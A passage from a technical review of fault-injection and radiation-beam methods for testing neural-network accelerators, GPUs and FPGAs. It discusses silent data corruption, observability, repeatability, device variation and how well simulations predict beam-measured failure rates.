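The scanner added only about 0.3% to the number of logic cells in use, but the researchers had to leave it idle during the exposure because it would have repaired the configuration faults almost as soon as they occurred. They estimated that neutrons would flip about eight configuration bits per minute, or about 1,300 over the whole exposure, but they counted 2,932 wrong outputs. Flips in other memories may account for some of the difference, and a single configuration fault can spoil several runs in a row, so the researchers could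 not infer the number of faults from the outputs. They also could not tell whether a particular failure began in the configuration memory or in a cache.

### 39 wrong answers without an alarm

Memon and colleagues recorded much less in their proton test. One chip on their board combined Arm processors running Linux with an FPGA that held Tensil, an open-source accelerator with a 16-by-16 systolic array. A separate memory chip, without error correction, stored the weights and intermediate results. ResNet-20 repeatedly classified the same ten small photographs in random order.

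The researchers divided the work into blocks of 100 inferences. At the start of each block, the software loaded the FPGA's configuration, tested ten megabytes of the external memory and measured the board's supply voltages and currents. At the end, it measured the voltages and currents again and reloaded the configuration and the model. For each inference, the researchers kept the image's number, its correct class and the predicted class, but not the scores.

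In one block, at a proton energy of 58 MeV, the first 61 predictions were correct. The other 39 were all "bird", although none of the ten photographs shows a bird. None of the ordinary monitors raised an alarm.

| Monitor | Reading | Why it missed the errors |
|---|---|---|
| Inference program | running normally | it showed only that the program had not crashed |
| Timing of results | one every 23–24 milliseconds | the wrong results arrived on schedule |
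| Linux kernel log | no related message | errors inside this accelerator do not produce kernel messages |
| Memory test | passed | it ran before the inferences and covered 0.5% of the memory |
| Supply voltages and currents | within the usual range | the software measured them only before and after the inferences |

Only the comparison with the correct classes, which the researchers had added for the experiment, revealed the errors. In normal use, nobody knows the correct class in advance. However, a simple check for classes that should not occur would have caught the first "bird" in this test.

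The researchers could rule out some causes from the sequence of classes. If the output had frozen, it would have repeated the last correct answer, "dog". If all the scores had become zero, the program would have chosen the first class on its list, "airplane". An old image left in the input could not have produced "bird". The fault must also have taken effect between the 61st and 62nd inferences, in something the system does not refresh between images.

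This left several possibilities, including a damaged weight or bias in the external memory, a stuck accumulator, and a fault that made the accelerator skip layers. The ten scores could have helped distinguish them. A damaged bias in the last layer would have changed the score for "bird" by the same amount every time and left the other nine unchanged. A stuck accumulator would probably have affected earlier layers too, and so changed other scores.

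The scheduled reload ended the sequence after 39 wrong answers, so nobody knows how long the sequence would have lasted. The next block did not finish, so it is also unclear whether the reload removed the fault. If the same fault caused both problems, it was somewhere the reload did not reach, which would rule out all three possibilities.

Memon and colleagues found one other case of silent data corruption, a block at 40 MeV with three wrong answers. The order of the answers was not preserved, so one fault or several could have caused them. Seven more events stopped the work. Two of these needed a restart of the program, four needed a reboot or reset, and one ended only after the researchers stopped the beam and switched the power off and on. The researchers received all information from Linux through one USB connection, so a broken connection could have looked like a crash.

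The researchers may also have missed some silent errors, because records of the classes survived for only 62 of the 92 blocks. In the run at 58 MeV, the eight completed blocks without records were the same eight in which the chip's memory had reported corrected errors. If records were more likely to disappear when something was wrong, the count of two is too low.

### Why beam width did not reveal the cause

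The researchers used two beam widths, nominally two and four centimetres. The narrow beam mainly covered the chip, and the wide beam also covered the external memory and other parts of the board. All nine events occurred under the wide beam, which delivered only 45% of the protons counted during monitored operation. This suggests that some of the faults began outside the chip.

A fair comparison has to use energies at which the researchers tested both widths, which leaves only three of the seven interruptions. One occurred at 20 MeV, where the wide beam delivered 39.6% of the protons, and two at 40 MeV, where it delivered 19.9%. If width made no difference, the probability that all three would fall under the wide beam is

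0.396 × 0.199² ≈ 0.016

or 1.6%. But the result depends on how one reads the incomplete records, for example on whether two failures in succession were really one event. Other readings that the researchers consider raise the probability to as much as 46%.

The order of the runs is a more serious problem. Both runs with the narrow beam came first, so the board had already absorbed a substantial dose of radiation before the researchers used the wide beam. Beam width, run order and accumulated dose changed together, so the experiment cannot separate their effects. The researchers also did not run the narrow beam at 58 MeV, the energy that produced the 39 wrong answers. Memon and colleagues therefore do not attribute the wrong answers to the external memory.

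The researchers could have addressed this problem by alternating the two widths or choosing their order at random, without observing anything more inside the chip. Checksums of the stored model would have shown whether its weights were damaged, whatever the order of the runs. Tensil's circuit description is public, so the researchers could also have added monitors to the accelerator, but they tested it without any to obtain a baseline for later work.

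### A readable memory and two unexplained collapses

Nijsink and colleagues made their neutron test at ChipIR more observable. They ran ODIN, an open-source spiking processor, on a flash-based FPGA and added circuits that let a computer read and write two of ODIN's memories. One holds the synapses, which are the weights of a spiking network, and the other holds the neuron states. ODIN can also learn while it runs by adjusting its synapses to neuron activity.

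The network classified handwritten digits with an accuracy of about 82%. In the short runs, it processed 6,000 images in 20 to 22 minutes. The researchers completed 21 of these runs with learning on and 21 with it off, and accuracy remained stable in both cases. They compared copies of the synaptic memory from before and after the exposure and found 492 flipped bits, from which they calculated the cross-section. They counted flips only in the runs without learning, because learning also changes the synapses and a copy of the memory does not show whether a neutron or learning changed a given bit.

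The two collapses occurred in the long runs of 60,000 images each. Beam time was limited, so the researchers did all six of these long runs with learning switched on.

Flips in the synaptic memory do not explain these collapses well. At the measured rate, each long run would have caused about a dozen flips in the part of the memory that the network used. The researchers simulated longer exposures by flipping synaptic bits at that rate. Accuracy mostly declined gradually over the equivalent of hundreds of hours in the beam, although it sometimes dropped early when they injected 120 hours' worth of flips at once. This supports their suspicion that faults elsewhere caused the collapses.

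Nijsink and colleagues describe their set-up as providing "full internal state observability", but they also conclude that future tests need more of it. Both statements make sense if being able to read the memories is distinguished from recording their contents. The computer could read both memories, but the published analysis of flipped bits covers only the synaptic memory. A copy made after a four-hour run does not show what changed when accuracy collapsed or, with learning switched on, which changes were faults. The researchers plan to log flips in both memories in finer detail during exposure, which could at least show whether the neuron states changed just before a collapse.

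### How much of the low grade is due to radiation

The proton test produced one class per image, while the neutron test on ODIN produced copies of a 262,144-bit memory. This difference came from the circuits the researchers had added and the data they chose to keep, rather than from the beams. Tensil uses 16-bit numbers, so all ten scores would have taken only 20 bytes per image. Agiakatsikas and colleagues compared numerical outputs, so they could detect errors during beam tests that Memon and colleagues could not.

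Ruospo and colleagues also rate platform-based injection "Low" for observability, although it involves no beam. With both platform-based and beam injection, experimenters usually see only the outputs. They cannot observe the scheduling circuits of a commercial GPU, whether software or a neutron causes the fault. The low grade is therefore partly due to the chip and its instruments, and a researcher who can modify the design can improve observability considerably.

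Radiation testing adds uncertainty about the fault itself. An experimenter who injects a fault by software has a record of where and when it occurred, even if nothing else inside the chip is visible, but one who uses a beam has to infer the fault from its effects. A flipped bit in memory may remain there until someone reads it, but a flip in a register can disappear within one clock cycle and leave only a wrong result later in the computation.

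More monitors would reduce this uncertainty but could not remove it. No ordinary connection could carry terabytes per second out of a running chip, so the experimenter has to choose in advance what to record. The monitors are also in the beam, so it can cause faults in them too. Nijsink and colleagues triplicated their communication circuits for this reason, and the extra copies take up space on the chip.

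"Low" is therefore a fair observability grade for a beam test of a closed commercial chip. It is too low for the effects of faults in an FPGA design with readable memories, although even there it is often right for the cause of an individual failure. Ahmadilivani's different grades for physical platforms and radiation are easier to defend than the equal grades from Ruospo and colleagues, because an experimenter who already knows the fault can learn more from the same chip and monitors.

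## Repeatability: running the same experiment again

An experimenter who can repeat an injection can partly make up for poor observability by recording more the second time. Memon and colleagues could not do this after their proton test, because they could not make the fault behind the 39 wrong answers occur again.

Arlat and colleagues consider repeatability especially desirable for removing design flaws from a fault-tolerance mechanism. After correcting a flaw, an engineer wants to inject the same fault again to see whether the mechanism now catches it.

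### Four abilities under one name

The literature uses "repeatability" and related words for at least four abilities.

| Ability | What stays the same | Example of an experiment without it |
|---|---|---|
| Exact repetition | the fault's place, time and kind, and the computation it strikes | any exposure to a particle beam |
| Reuse of the framework | the injection tool and its set-up | a script that works with only one network |
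| Reuse of the device | the physical chip, in working order | a test that continues until the chip fails |
| Statistical reproducibility | the results, within sampling error | electromagnetic interference on MARS |

Arlat and colleagues use "repeatability" to mean exact repetition of an experiment, while Ruospo and colleagues use it to mean reuse of the framework. A tool can allow one without the other. For example, a tool that damages a random weight and keeps no record is easy to reuse, but its user cannot repeat any particular fault.

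Arlat and colleagues argue that repeating an experiment exactly requires a high degree of control over where and when faults are injected. Results can be statistically reproducible without that control, because the individual faults can differ as long as they come from the same distribution. A californium source emits ions at random but at a steady average rate, so over many hits the sensitive parts of a chip cause errors in stable proportions. In the MARS experiments, heavy-ion results agreed statistically between different specimens of the target chips.

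However, random methods give such agreement only if the disturbance is stable. Electromagnetic interference also gave little control, and its results were hard to reproduce. Two campaigns that used the same metal plates and the same voltage gave very different results. They were not true repetitions, because they targeted different units of the node and used different error checks, but Arlat and colleagues found one odd enough to leave out of their later analysis.

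Requiring control over time is slightly too strong. The software technique on MARS corrupted the program before loading it, which gave less control over time than injection during the run, yet its repeatability was very high. The fault must occur at the same moment in every run, but the experimenter does not have to be able to choose that moment. The extreme case is a chip with a permanently stuck wire, a fault that nobody chose but that is present in every run.

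Repeating a fault also does not always repeat the error. Repeating the error is harder in a system of several computers, because all of them have to be in the same state relative to each other as in the earlier run when the fault occurs. This was easier in MARS than it would be in most systems, because its nodes acted at times fixed in advance.

### Can an irradiated chip be used again?

Ruospo and colleagues grade radiation "Medium-Low" for repeatability, although they also say that experiments cannot be repeated because most irradiated devices cannot be reused. In their paragraph on cost, however, they mention irreparable damage only "in some cases". They give no figures for either claim, and whether a device can be reused depends on the type of particle and the dose.

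Charged particles gradually build up charge in a chip's insulating layers, which degrades the chip. Engineers measure the absorbed energy as total ionising dose, in rad. A single particle can also flip a bit immediately, usually without damaging the chip. An experimenter can therefore reuse a chip if it produces enough bit flips and wrong results before the accumulated dose begins to affect it.

In *Towards a future space-based, highly scalable AI infrastructure system design*, Agüera y Arcas, Beals and colleagues (2025) tested whether Google's Trillium TPU, a chip built for neural networks, could work aboard satellites. They exposed the chips to protons while the chips ran memory tests, arithmetic tests and a transformer, the type of network behind language models. In the intended orbit, a shielded chip would receive about 150 rad per year, or 750 rad in a five-year mission.

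The memory stacks next to the processor were the most sensitive to dose and began to show irregularities after 2,000 rad. The other tests continued to work up to 15,000 rad, which was the highest dose the researchers gave a single chip and as much as it would receive in a century in orbit. They found no permanent failure due to dose.

Silent data corruption was far more frequent. It occurred about once every 17 rad, so one chip would produce about 118 such events before reaching 2,000 rad. An experimenter could divide that dose into ten separate exposures of 200 rad, each with about 12 silent corruptions. A second chip could then show whether the results are statistically reproducible. If both chips are equally sensitive, their counts k₁ and k₂ at the same dose should differ by no more than

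1.96 × √(k₁ + k₂)

in 95% of cases, which is about 30 events here.

The memory results need more careful interpretation. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues counted 203 memory errors that the error-correcting code could not repair, averaging one per 44 rad, which implies a total exposure of about 8,900 rad. Unless at least five chips shared that dose, some of the errors came from memory that had already passed the 2,000-rad mark.

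A chip that still works may have become more or less sensitive to further particles. A functional test alone would not reveal this, so an experimenter who wants to reuse the chip should compare its error rates at the beginning and end of the exposure.

Neutrons deposit much less ionising dose than the same number of protons, because they have no charge and ionise silicon only indirectly, through fragments of the atomic nuclei they hit. The 15,000 rad in the TPU test correspond to about 1.2 × 10¹¹ protons per square centimetre. Nijsink and colleagues calculated their cross-section from almost exactly the same fluence of neutrons, which does less ionising damage. Their runs at ChipIR lasted nearly 40 hours in total, and they could hardly have completed them if the beam had regularly ruined a board in one run.

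Neutrons can cause lasting damage, partly by knocking atoms out of place in the silicon crystal. The survey by Ruospo and colleagues mentions stuck-at faults in the neutron-irradiated memory chip that held a network's weights. A memory with a few stuck cells is still usable, but the experimenter has to find and exclude those cells before the next run.

A single heavy ion can destroy a chip at any dose by triggering a latch-up. The MARS researchers therefore used a circuit that cut the chip's power when the current rose above a threshold. After each failure, they restarted the node, reloaded its software and exposed it again.

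The claim that irradiated devices usually cannot be reused is therefore too strong for tests of transient errors, at least with neutrons and moderate doses of protons, though it fits tests that measure the dose at which a chip fails.

### Stored fault lists and random seeds

In a software-level simulation, the experimenter can store the faults themselves. Gräfe, Sha and colleagues (2023), in *Large-Scale Application of Fault Injection into PyTorch Models*, extended the existing tool PyTorchFI to do this. Their version, PyTorchALFI, draws all the faults before the run and writes them into a matrix with one column per fault. For a fault in a layer's output, the column gives the image's place in its batch, the layer, the channel, the position within the channel, and either the bit to flip or a replacement number.

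The number of columns in the matrix is the number of images times the number of passes through them times the number of faults per image. A campaign with 1,000 images, two passes and three faults per image needs 6,000 columns. The tool saves the matrix in a file that the experimenter can reload for another experiment. A second file records each number before and after the injection, and a third contains all the settings.

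The order of the images also matters, because the tool takes faults from the matrix in sequence and applies each one to whichever image is being processed at that point. Gräfe and colleagues turn off image shuffling in their example code and record each image's identity, so that a user can later reproduce a fault on a single image.

Reusing the same faults makes comparisons between networks more precise. Suppose 100 of 10,000 faults cause a failure in a network, and only 60 do so after the designer adds a protection scheme. If the protected network received a new random sample, the difference of 40 has a standard deviation of about

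√(100 + 60) ≈ 12.6

and a 95% interval from about 15 to 65. If both networks received the same faults, only the faults whose outcome changed add to the uncertainty. When the scheme prevents 40 failures and causes no new ones, the standard deviation is

√40 ≈ 6.3

and the interval runs from about 28 to 52. With new random samples, the experimenter would need about four times as many injections for the same precision.

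A stored fault list fits only one architecture. PyTorchALFI identifies a layer by its number, so adding a convolutional layer can change the numbers of all later layers. Gräfe and colleagues suggest using the tool to compare a network with a version pruned of its less important parts. If pruning removes a whole channel, the experimenter has to decide what to do with the faults listed for that channel.

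Storing a random seed takes less space than storing a list of faults. A program generates its sequence of pseudo-random numbers from the seed, so the same program with the same seed draws the same faults. But if a software update makes the program draw one extra random number, every later fault may change, while the faults in a stored list stay the same.

Exact repetition can also give false confidence. Arlat and colleagues write that repeatability normally implies reproducibility, and a rerun of the 10,000 faults above will produce the same 100 failures, but this only confirms that the program is deterministic. A different random sample could easily contain 28 more or fewer failures, and only a run with a new seed can show how much the result depends on the sample.

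### When fault-free runs differ

A stored fault has the same effect only if the computation around it is also the same. On a GPU, many threads may contribute to one sum, and in some operations the order of the additions varies from run to run. The order can change the total because the processor rounds the result of each floating-point addition. In 32-bit floats, (100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 gives 0 because the format cannot represent 100,000,001, while (100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 gives 1.

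The differences between runs of a real network are usually tiny, but a bit flip can magnify them. Suppose an activation is exactly 1.0 in one run and 0.99999994, the next smaller 32-bit float, in another. Flipping the top exponent bit turns 1.0 into infinity, but it turns 0.99999994 into about 3.4 × 10³⁸, the largest finite 32-bit float. A check for infinite values would catch only the first error, although the experimenter injected the same fault at the same place in both runs.

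Variation between fault-free runs also makes the golden run a less reliable reference. If the outputs of two fault-free runs differ slightly, an exact comparison will count the difference as silent data corruption. The MARS researchers first ran their system extensively without faults and confirmed that nodes with the same input produced the same outputs in the same order. Someone using a GPU can likewise repeat the fault-free run, measure how much the outputs vary and count only larger differences as errors, though this threshold will hide some real errors. If the library offers a version of the operation that adds in a fixed order, using it avoids the problem but is usually slower.

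Experiments on integer networks are easier to repeat because integer addition gives the same total in any order, as long as no sum exceeds the available range. Circuit simulations are also usually deterministic, and Tonetto and colleagues obtained identical faulty results from two different injection tools. The "High" grade is therefore justified for circuit simulation, but repeatability on a GPU depends on which operations the network uses and how the experimenter configures them.

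### The same bit on another chip

An experimenter can flip the same configuration bit on several FPGAs, but the effect may differ between them. In *Device- and Temperature Dependency of Systematic Fault Injection Results*, Fibich, Horauer and Obermaisser (2021) injected faults into the configuration memories of 16 Xilinx Artix-7 chips and ten Lattice iCE40 chips running a test circuit. The set of critical bits varied between chips of the same type, especially among the bits that control the wiring. On the Artix-7 chips, temperature also affected the results.

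This matters to anyone who divides a long campaign among several boards to save time. Ruospo and colleagues list such parallel work as an advantage of platform-based injection, but they also cite the FPGA study to warn that working in parallel may produce inaccurate results. Their "High" repeatability grade for platforms does not reflect that warning.

*Bitstream-Level Interconnect Fault Characterization for SRAM-based FPGAs* (2023), a later paper by the same three researchers, gives figures for two effects of a flipped wiring bit. An "input antenna" fault connects an unused wire to the input side of a route, and a "conflict" fault short-circuits two routes. The paper calls a fault critical if it disturbs the logical value on the wire.

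| Chips | Fault type | Faults injected | Critical on at least one chip | Critical on every chip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 Artix-7 | input antenna | 190,067 | 11.6% | 11.0% |
| 4 Artix-7 | conflict | 17,988 | 100% | 100% |
| 10 iCE40 | input antenna | 29,107 | 22.1% | 4.95% |
| 10 iCE40 | conflict | 4,223 | 98.5% | 86.3% |

On the iCE40, more than three-quarters of the input antenna faults that were critical on at least one chip were harmless on another. The extra wire may carry a signal that conflicts with the correct one, and the result depends on which of the two circuits drives the wire more strongly. When they are almost equally strong, small differences in manufacturing, supply voltage or temperature could change the result. Fibich and colleagues therefore recommend using several chips and controlling the temperature and power supply.

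The difference between the two families is probably smaller than it looks, because the researchers tested ten iCE40 chips but only four Artix-7 chips. Testing more chips makes it more likely that a fault will be critical on one and harmless on another.

These experiments did not involve neural networks, so they do not show how much a network's failure rate would vary. Two chips could have the same percentage of critical bits even if the critical bits themselves differed. Both chips might then give the same overall failure rate, but a designer who wants to protect particular bits would get a different list from each.

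### Temperature and a second day

Temperature can strongly affect the fault rate when a chip operates close to its limits. *Exceeding Conservative Limits* (2020) tested FPGA boards in a heat chamber, lowering the supply voltage of their memory blocks until bits began to fail. On one board, the fault rate fell by more than a factor of three when the temperature rose by 30 °C. If the change was exponential, a 5 °C difference between two days would alter the fault rate by about 20%.

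*Characterizing the Fault Response of the Intel Neural Compute Stick 2* reports a similar problem in experiments that disturbed the stick with electromagnetic pulses. The stick slowed its clock when it became too warm, and fault rates then varied noticeably between trials. The researchers used a fan to prevent this. They also reloaded the network between trials and checked its output on a reference image, so that damage from one trial would not affect the next.

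To test repeatability, they ran 64 trials with the same settings on each of two days.

| Outcome | Day 1 | Day 2 |
|---|---|---|
| No measured change | 53 | 52 |
| Small loss of accuracy | 0 | 1 |
| Severe loss of accuracy until the network was reloaded | 10 | 10 |
| Device stopped responding | 1 | 1 |

The agreement between the two days is partly luck, because with samples of this size the number of severe losses could differ by about eight through chance alone. A real increase from 16% to 25% could therefore have gone unnoticed. The researchers had seen larger differences between days elsewhere, and attribute them to settings close to the point where pulses begin to cause faults, where a slight change in conditions can determine whether a pulse has any effect.

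The experiment produced similar counts each time, but the individual faults differed. The researchers recorded the full outputs for 22 severe losses of accuracy, all with the same pulse settings. In ten cases, the network favoured a small group of classes. In the other 12, it gave the same class for every image, but that class differed between cases. The timing of the pulse relative to the inference also varied by milliseconds.

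It is unclear how far the results apply elsewhere, because the researchers tested only one stick and did not log the room temperature. They also did not run an equally long series without pulses, which could have shown whether overheating or the USB connection sometimes caused similar errors. They think either problem is unlikely to explain the severe losses, which were concentrated at particular places on the chip.

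### What others need to repeat a campaign

An outsider can repeat a campaign only if its authors publish enough information. The literature review *Resilience of Deep Learning applications* classified 76 papers and marked a paper as reproducible if its software was available or if it described the method in enough detail for others to replicate. Only 21 papers received the mark, and 14 of those had released their software. The mark is lenient because it does not require anyone to have repeated the work.

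The review's classification also shows that a high repeatability grade does little to help outsiders. Only six of the 14 papers on application-level analysis methods received the mark, although repetition should be easiest at that level. One of the ten papers on hardware-level methods received it, and none of the six papers in the review that used radiation did.

The information that others need depends on the method.

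| Method | Information to publish |
|---|---|
| Software-level simulation | trained weights, number format, images and their order, fault list or seed with software versions, duration of each fault |
| Hardware-level simulation | circuit description, program and input data, simulator version, signal and clock cycle of each fault |
| Platform-based injection | device type and number of specimens, software versions or FPGA configuration, temperature and supply voltage, variation between fault-free runs |
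| Radiation-based injection | particle type and energy at the chip, fluence, earlier dose of each device, order of the runs, time of each event |

Every campaign also has to define its outcomes precisely. The Intel study counted a change in accuracy of more than one percentage point as a fault effect. With 64 images, a single changed prediction exceeds that limit, and the researchers say this is why their tests with few images had no "unchanged" trials. But a pulse without effect should leave every prediction as it was, so the threshold alone cannot explain the result. A baseline from a different set of images could explain it, but a reader would need the baseline for each set of images to check this.

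To repeat a beam test, another laboratory would have to reproduce the beam's path to the chip as well as its nominal energy. The protons in the TPU test left the accelerator at 67 MeV but passed through the chassis, part of a heatsink and the circuit board, so they reached the chip with lower and more varied energies. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues describe this path. Smaller omissions also affect repeatability. Memon and colleagues shuffled their photographs without a fixed seed, so nobody can reproduce even the sequence of inputs.

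Nobody can repeat the individual faults in a beam, so other laboratories can only check whether their results agree statistically. They need the number of events as well as the rate to do this. Suppose one laboratory finds a silent corruption every 17 rad and another finds one every 20 rad, each after 2,000 rad. The counts are about 118 and 100, and chance could easily explain the difference. After 20,000 rad each, spread over several chips, the counts would be about 1,180 and 1,000, and the difference would be very unlikely to be due to chance.

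## Whether control and visibility cost realism

Beam tests do badly on all three criteria, but engineers still use them because they expose the actual chip to real particles. Software-level simulation does well on all three, but its faults may not resemble real ones. These two methods seem to show that control and visibility come at the expense of realism. *NPU-Aware Fault Injection and Statistical Sensitivity Analysis for CNN Reliability Evaluation* (2026) takes a typical version of this view, stating that radiation tests show the hardware's behaviour most authentically but are hard to reproduce, while software-level injection is efficient but does not account for the hardware.

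The argument's premises are that a model becomes easier to control and inspect as it leaves out more of the hardware, and that real faults occur in the hardware it leaves out. If both are true, the methods with the most control and visibility should describe real failures least accurately.

Ruospo and colleagues call realism "exactness" and define it as how close an injection procedure is to reality. The definition does not specify which results have to be realistic. An engineer may want to know the failure rate, the kinds of failure or only which of two protection schemes works better, and a method can be accurate for one of these but not another.

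### Circuit detail costs time

Circuit simulation models the hardware in detail and still gives precise control, so control does not require leaving the hardware out of the model. Ruospo and colleagues accordingly rate hardware-level simulation above platform-based injection for controllability, observability and exactness, and equal to it for repeatability. It does worse on only two of their eight properties, because each injection takes longer and the method becomes available later in the design process.

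Visibility can also increase with the detail of the hardware model. In *Soft Error Effects on Arm Microprocessors*, Bodmann, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2021) rate observability as very high for RTL simulation but only medium for software injection. The survey by Ruospo and colleagues ranks the two in the opposite order. The difference makes sense if observability includes the state of the hardware. The 2021 comparison also puts the time for a study at hours with software injection and years with RTL simulation.

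The main drawback of circuit detail is slow simulation. Ruospo and colleagues report that one RTL inference of a seven-layer network takes 25 minutes. At that rate, 10,000 injections run one after another would take 250,000 minutes, or about 174 days. The researchers also describe a way to process several images at once in different layers, which reduces simulation time by more than 60% and would shorten the campaign to just under 70 days. Even without this speedup, a hundred simulators working in parallel could finish the campaign in less than two days.

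Larger networks take much longer to simulate. Tonetto and colleagues simulated the first convolutional layer of ResNet-50 on a complete chip with a processor, memories and a systolic array. One pass took between 29 minutes and 6 hours 21 minutes, depending on the size of the array, so ten thousand passes would take between 200 days and seven years. When they simulated only the array, a pass took between 4 and 20 seconds. This is less realistic but gives the same control over the array.

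An FPGA can also provide circuit detail at high speed. *Late Breaking Result* (2025) describes a version of NVDLA, an open-source accelerator, with added circuitry that injects a chosen value, such as 0 or −1, at selected multipliers. When the selected multipliers shared a single fault setting, this circuitry took only 18 lookup tables, the small logic cells of an FPGA. The accelerator ran ResNet-18 2.5 times as fast as a single thread on a desktop processor. The experimenter has less control than in a simulator because they can inject faults only where the designer has added circuitry for it. But the faults occur in the accelerator's own arithmetic, so the "Low-Medium" exactness grade for platforms seems too low for this kind of experiment.

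### What changes when hardware is missing

The premise about missing hardware is stronger. Tonetto and colleagues injected nearly 42 million faults into ten networks, some in software and some in the simulated array. On average, 2.98% of the software faults changed the predicted class, compared with 0.55% of the faults in the array. The hardware masks some faults that a software model cannot represent. For example, a damaged weight has no effect if it is multiplied by an activation of zero and leaves the array before it is multiplied by another value.

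These percentages come from different lists of faults, so they do not show that software injection overestimates the failure rate in the field by a factor of five. The ranking of the networks is more informative, and it differed between the two methods. In software, two vision transformers, DeiT-T and DeiT-S, were by far the most fragile, at 9.95% and 9.02%, while MobileNetV2 had a rate of 2.67%. In the simulated array, MobileNetV2 was the most fragile at 1.00%, followed by the transformers at 0.91% and 0.85%. A designer who used only the software results would think the transformers were more than three times as fragile as MobileNetV2.

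A fault-injection experiment on a physical chip can still be unrealistic if the tool reaches only part of that chip. *GPU Reliability Assessment* (Yang, Papadimitriou and colleagues, 2024) compared NVBitFI, which corrupts the results of instructions on a real GPU, with a simulator that models the GPU's registers, shared memory and caches. The comparison used 11 programs for tasks such as image processing and linear algebra. The two methods differed on which program was more vulnerable in 23 of the 55 pairs (42%), when random rankings would differ in about half.

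Sampling error may have decided the order of some programs with similar results, but other differences between the methods were large. With NVBitFI, 74% of injections into a matrix program called LUD caused silent data corruption, which made LUD look like a priority for protection. In the simulator, LUD had very little silent data corruption. The results differ because NVBitFI corrupts only values that an instruction has just produced, while the simulator's failure probabilities also account for faults in unused hardware, which do no harm.

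Yang and colleagues then protected the programs by running every thread three times and taking a majority vote. In the NVBitFI experiments, this effectively eliminated silent data corruption, but some still occurred in the simulator. One cause was a fault in a part of the cache that held finished output. No later instruction read the damaged data, so NVBitFI could not have injected that fault, but the cache eventually wrote the data back to memory.

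The simulations took 1,258 machine-days, compared with ten for NVBitFI. Yang and colleagues treat the simulator's results as ground truth, although the simulator is also a model and they did not check it against a beam test.

Experimenters can still use a less detailed method if they limit their conclusions. *Calibrating the Checksum* (2026), for example, tests an error check for matrix multiplication by injecting errors at the level of the algorithm. It states that this does not reproduce the effects of faults in instructions or circuits, and treats those effects as outside its scope.

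### The same protections at two levels

The injection level can also affect which protection a designer chooses. *Evaluating Different Fault Injection Abstractions on the Assessment of DNN SW Hardening* compares three software protections that limit extreme activations in LeNet-5, ResNet-18 and MobileNetV2. Swap ReLU6 replaces ReLU with a version that caps values at 6. Ranger keeps activations within a valid range, and Adaptive Clipper limits activations and adjusts the weights.

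One study flipped bits in the weights or the neurons' outputs at the software level, and placed stuck-at faults in a GPU's registers and arithmetic units at the instruction level. One stuck bit can corrupt many numbers, so the researchers counted how often each stuck-at fault changed a value and used that count to set a comparable rate of bit flips in software. The instruction-level campaign took about 96 hours on one GPU, and the software campaign took about three hours on a larger cluster.

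The two levels produced different kinds of failure. Software injection never caused a crash or hang, while up to 47.5% of the register faults did. Software injection changed predictions in at most 10% of cases, but instruction-level injection did so in up to 31%.

The paper concludes that moving to the instruction level "changes completely" the ranking of the protections, but its accuracy figures support a weaker claim. The table shows which protection had the highest accuracy under faults in each case. The lower error rate is below one wrong bit in a million, and the higher is between one and ten in a million.

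| Network | Error rate | Faults in weights | Faults in neuron outputs | Faults in arithmetic units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet-5 | lower | Ranger, 97.4% | Adaptive Clipper, 95.7% | Ranger, 96.0% |
| LeNet-5 | higher | Adaptive Clipper, 95.0% | Adaptive Clipper, 94.0% | Adaptive Clipper, 91.6% |
| ResNet-18 | lower | Ranger, 74.9% | Ranger, 80.6% | Ranger, 82.0% |
| ResNet-18 | higher | Ranger, 43.9% | Ranger, 80.4% | Swap ReLU6, 71.7% |
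| MobileNetV2 | lower | Swap ReLU6, 84.1% | Ranger, 71.6% | Ranger, 75.2% |
| MobileNetV2 | higher | Swap ReLU6, 81.6% | Ranger, 68.1% | Ranger, 68.5% |

Injecting faults into arithmetic units instead of weights changes the best protection in three of the six rows. Injecting them into neuron outputs, still at the software level, instead of weights also changes it in three. The choice of target within the software model therefore mattered about as much as the choice of level.

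ResNet-18 provides the clearest evidence for the paper's conclusion. With faults in the weights at the higher error rate, Ranger ranks first, followed by Adaptive Clipper, the unprotected network and Swap ReLU6. Faults in the arithmetic units reverse this order exactly. Swap ReLU6 also reduces ResNet-18's fault-free accuracy from 88.1% to 72.8%, which neither ranking shows.

The MobileNetV2 results are less reliable. The injection method should not affect a protected network's fault-free accuracy, but the paper reports 76.4% and 84.1% for Adaptive Clipper at the two levels, and 82.5% and 72.8% for Swap ReLU6. The instruction-level figures are identical to those for ResNet-18, so they may be a copying error. The paper is also inconsistent about which protection best prevents changed predictions in MobileNetV2. In the results section, it is Swap ReLU6 at the software level and Adaptive Clipper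 at the instruction level, but the conclusion reverses them.

Without MobileNetV2, the best protection changes between weights and arithmetic units in only one of four rows. The study therefore shows that the injection level can reverse a ranking, but not that it usually does. The researchers reasonably trust the instruction-level ranking more because it is closer to the hardware, but they did not test either ranking against naturally occurring faults.

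### Predicted and measured failure rates

Beam tests allow a more direct check. In *Demystifying GPU Reliability*, Fernandes dos Santos, Hari and colleagues (2021) exposed two generations of Nvidia GPUs to neutrons while they ran 15 programs, including the object detectors YOLOv2 and YOLOv3. They compared the measured failure rates with predictions based on beam measurements of how often individual types of arithmetic unit and memory produced errors, and on fault-injection estimates of how often such errors would affect a program's output. They also adjusted the predictions for how busy each program kept the GPU.

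Most predictions for silent data corruption were within a factor of five of the measured rate, but two were off by factors of 142 and 167. The prediction was too low in 25 of 38 cases.

Even moderate errors can spoil a comparison if they go in opposite directions. On the older GPU with error correction switched off, the measured rate was 12 times the predicted rate for YOLOv2 but one-seventh of it for YOLOv3, so the predicted ratio between the two detectors was wrong by a factor of 84. The injection tools could not corrupt Nvidia's own libraries on this GPU, so the researchers used failure probabilities from the newer GPU, which may explain part of the error.

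The predictions for crashes and hangs were much worse. The average measured rate was 60 to 46,700 times the predicted rate, depending on the GPU and whether error correction was on. The predictions covered arithmetic, memory and data movement, but not the scheduler or the communication with the host computer, where many crashes probably begin.

Bodmann and colleagues made a similar comparison on two Arm processors, the Cortex-A5 and the Cortex-A9. They ran four ordinary programs, with and without Linux, and injected faults into a simulator that models the processors' main components. The table shows the largest factor by which the predicted and measured rates differed in either direction.

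| Failure | Cortex-A5 | Cortex-A9 |
|---|---|---|
| Silent data corruption | 4.3 | 39 |
| Crash of the program | 6.6 | 244 |
| Crash of the whole system under Linux | 4.7 | 62 |

For silent data corruption, ten of the 14 predictions were within a factor of five of the beam measurements. The other four were all for the Cortex-A9, where Bodmann and colleagues suspect that the beam caused too few failures for a precise measurement. A shortage of failures cannot easily explain the mismatch in crashes, because the beam produced at least ten times as many crashes as predicted for every program on the Cortex-A9.

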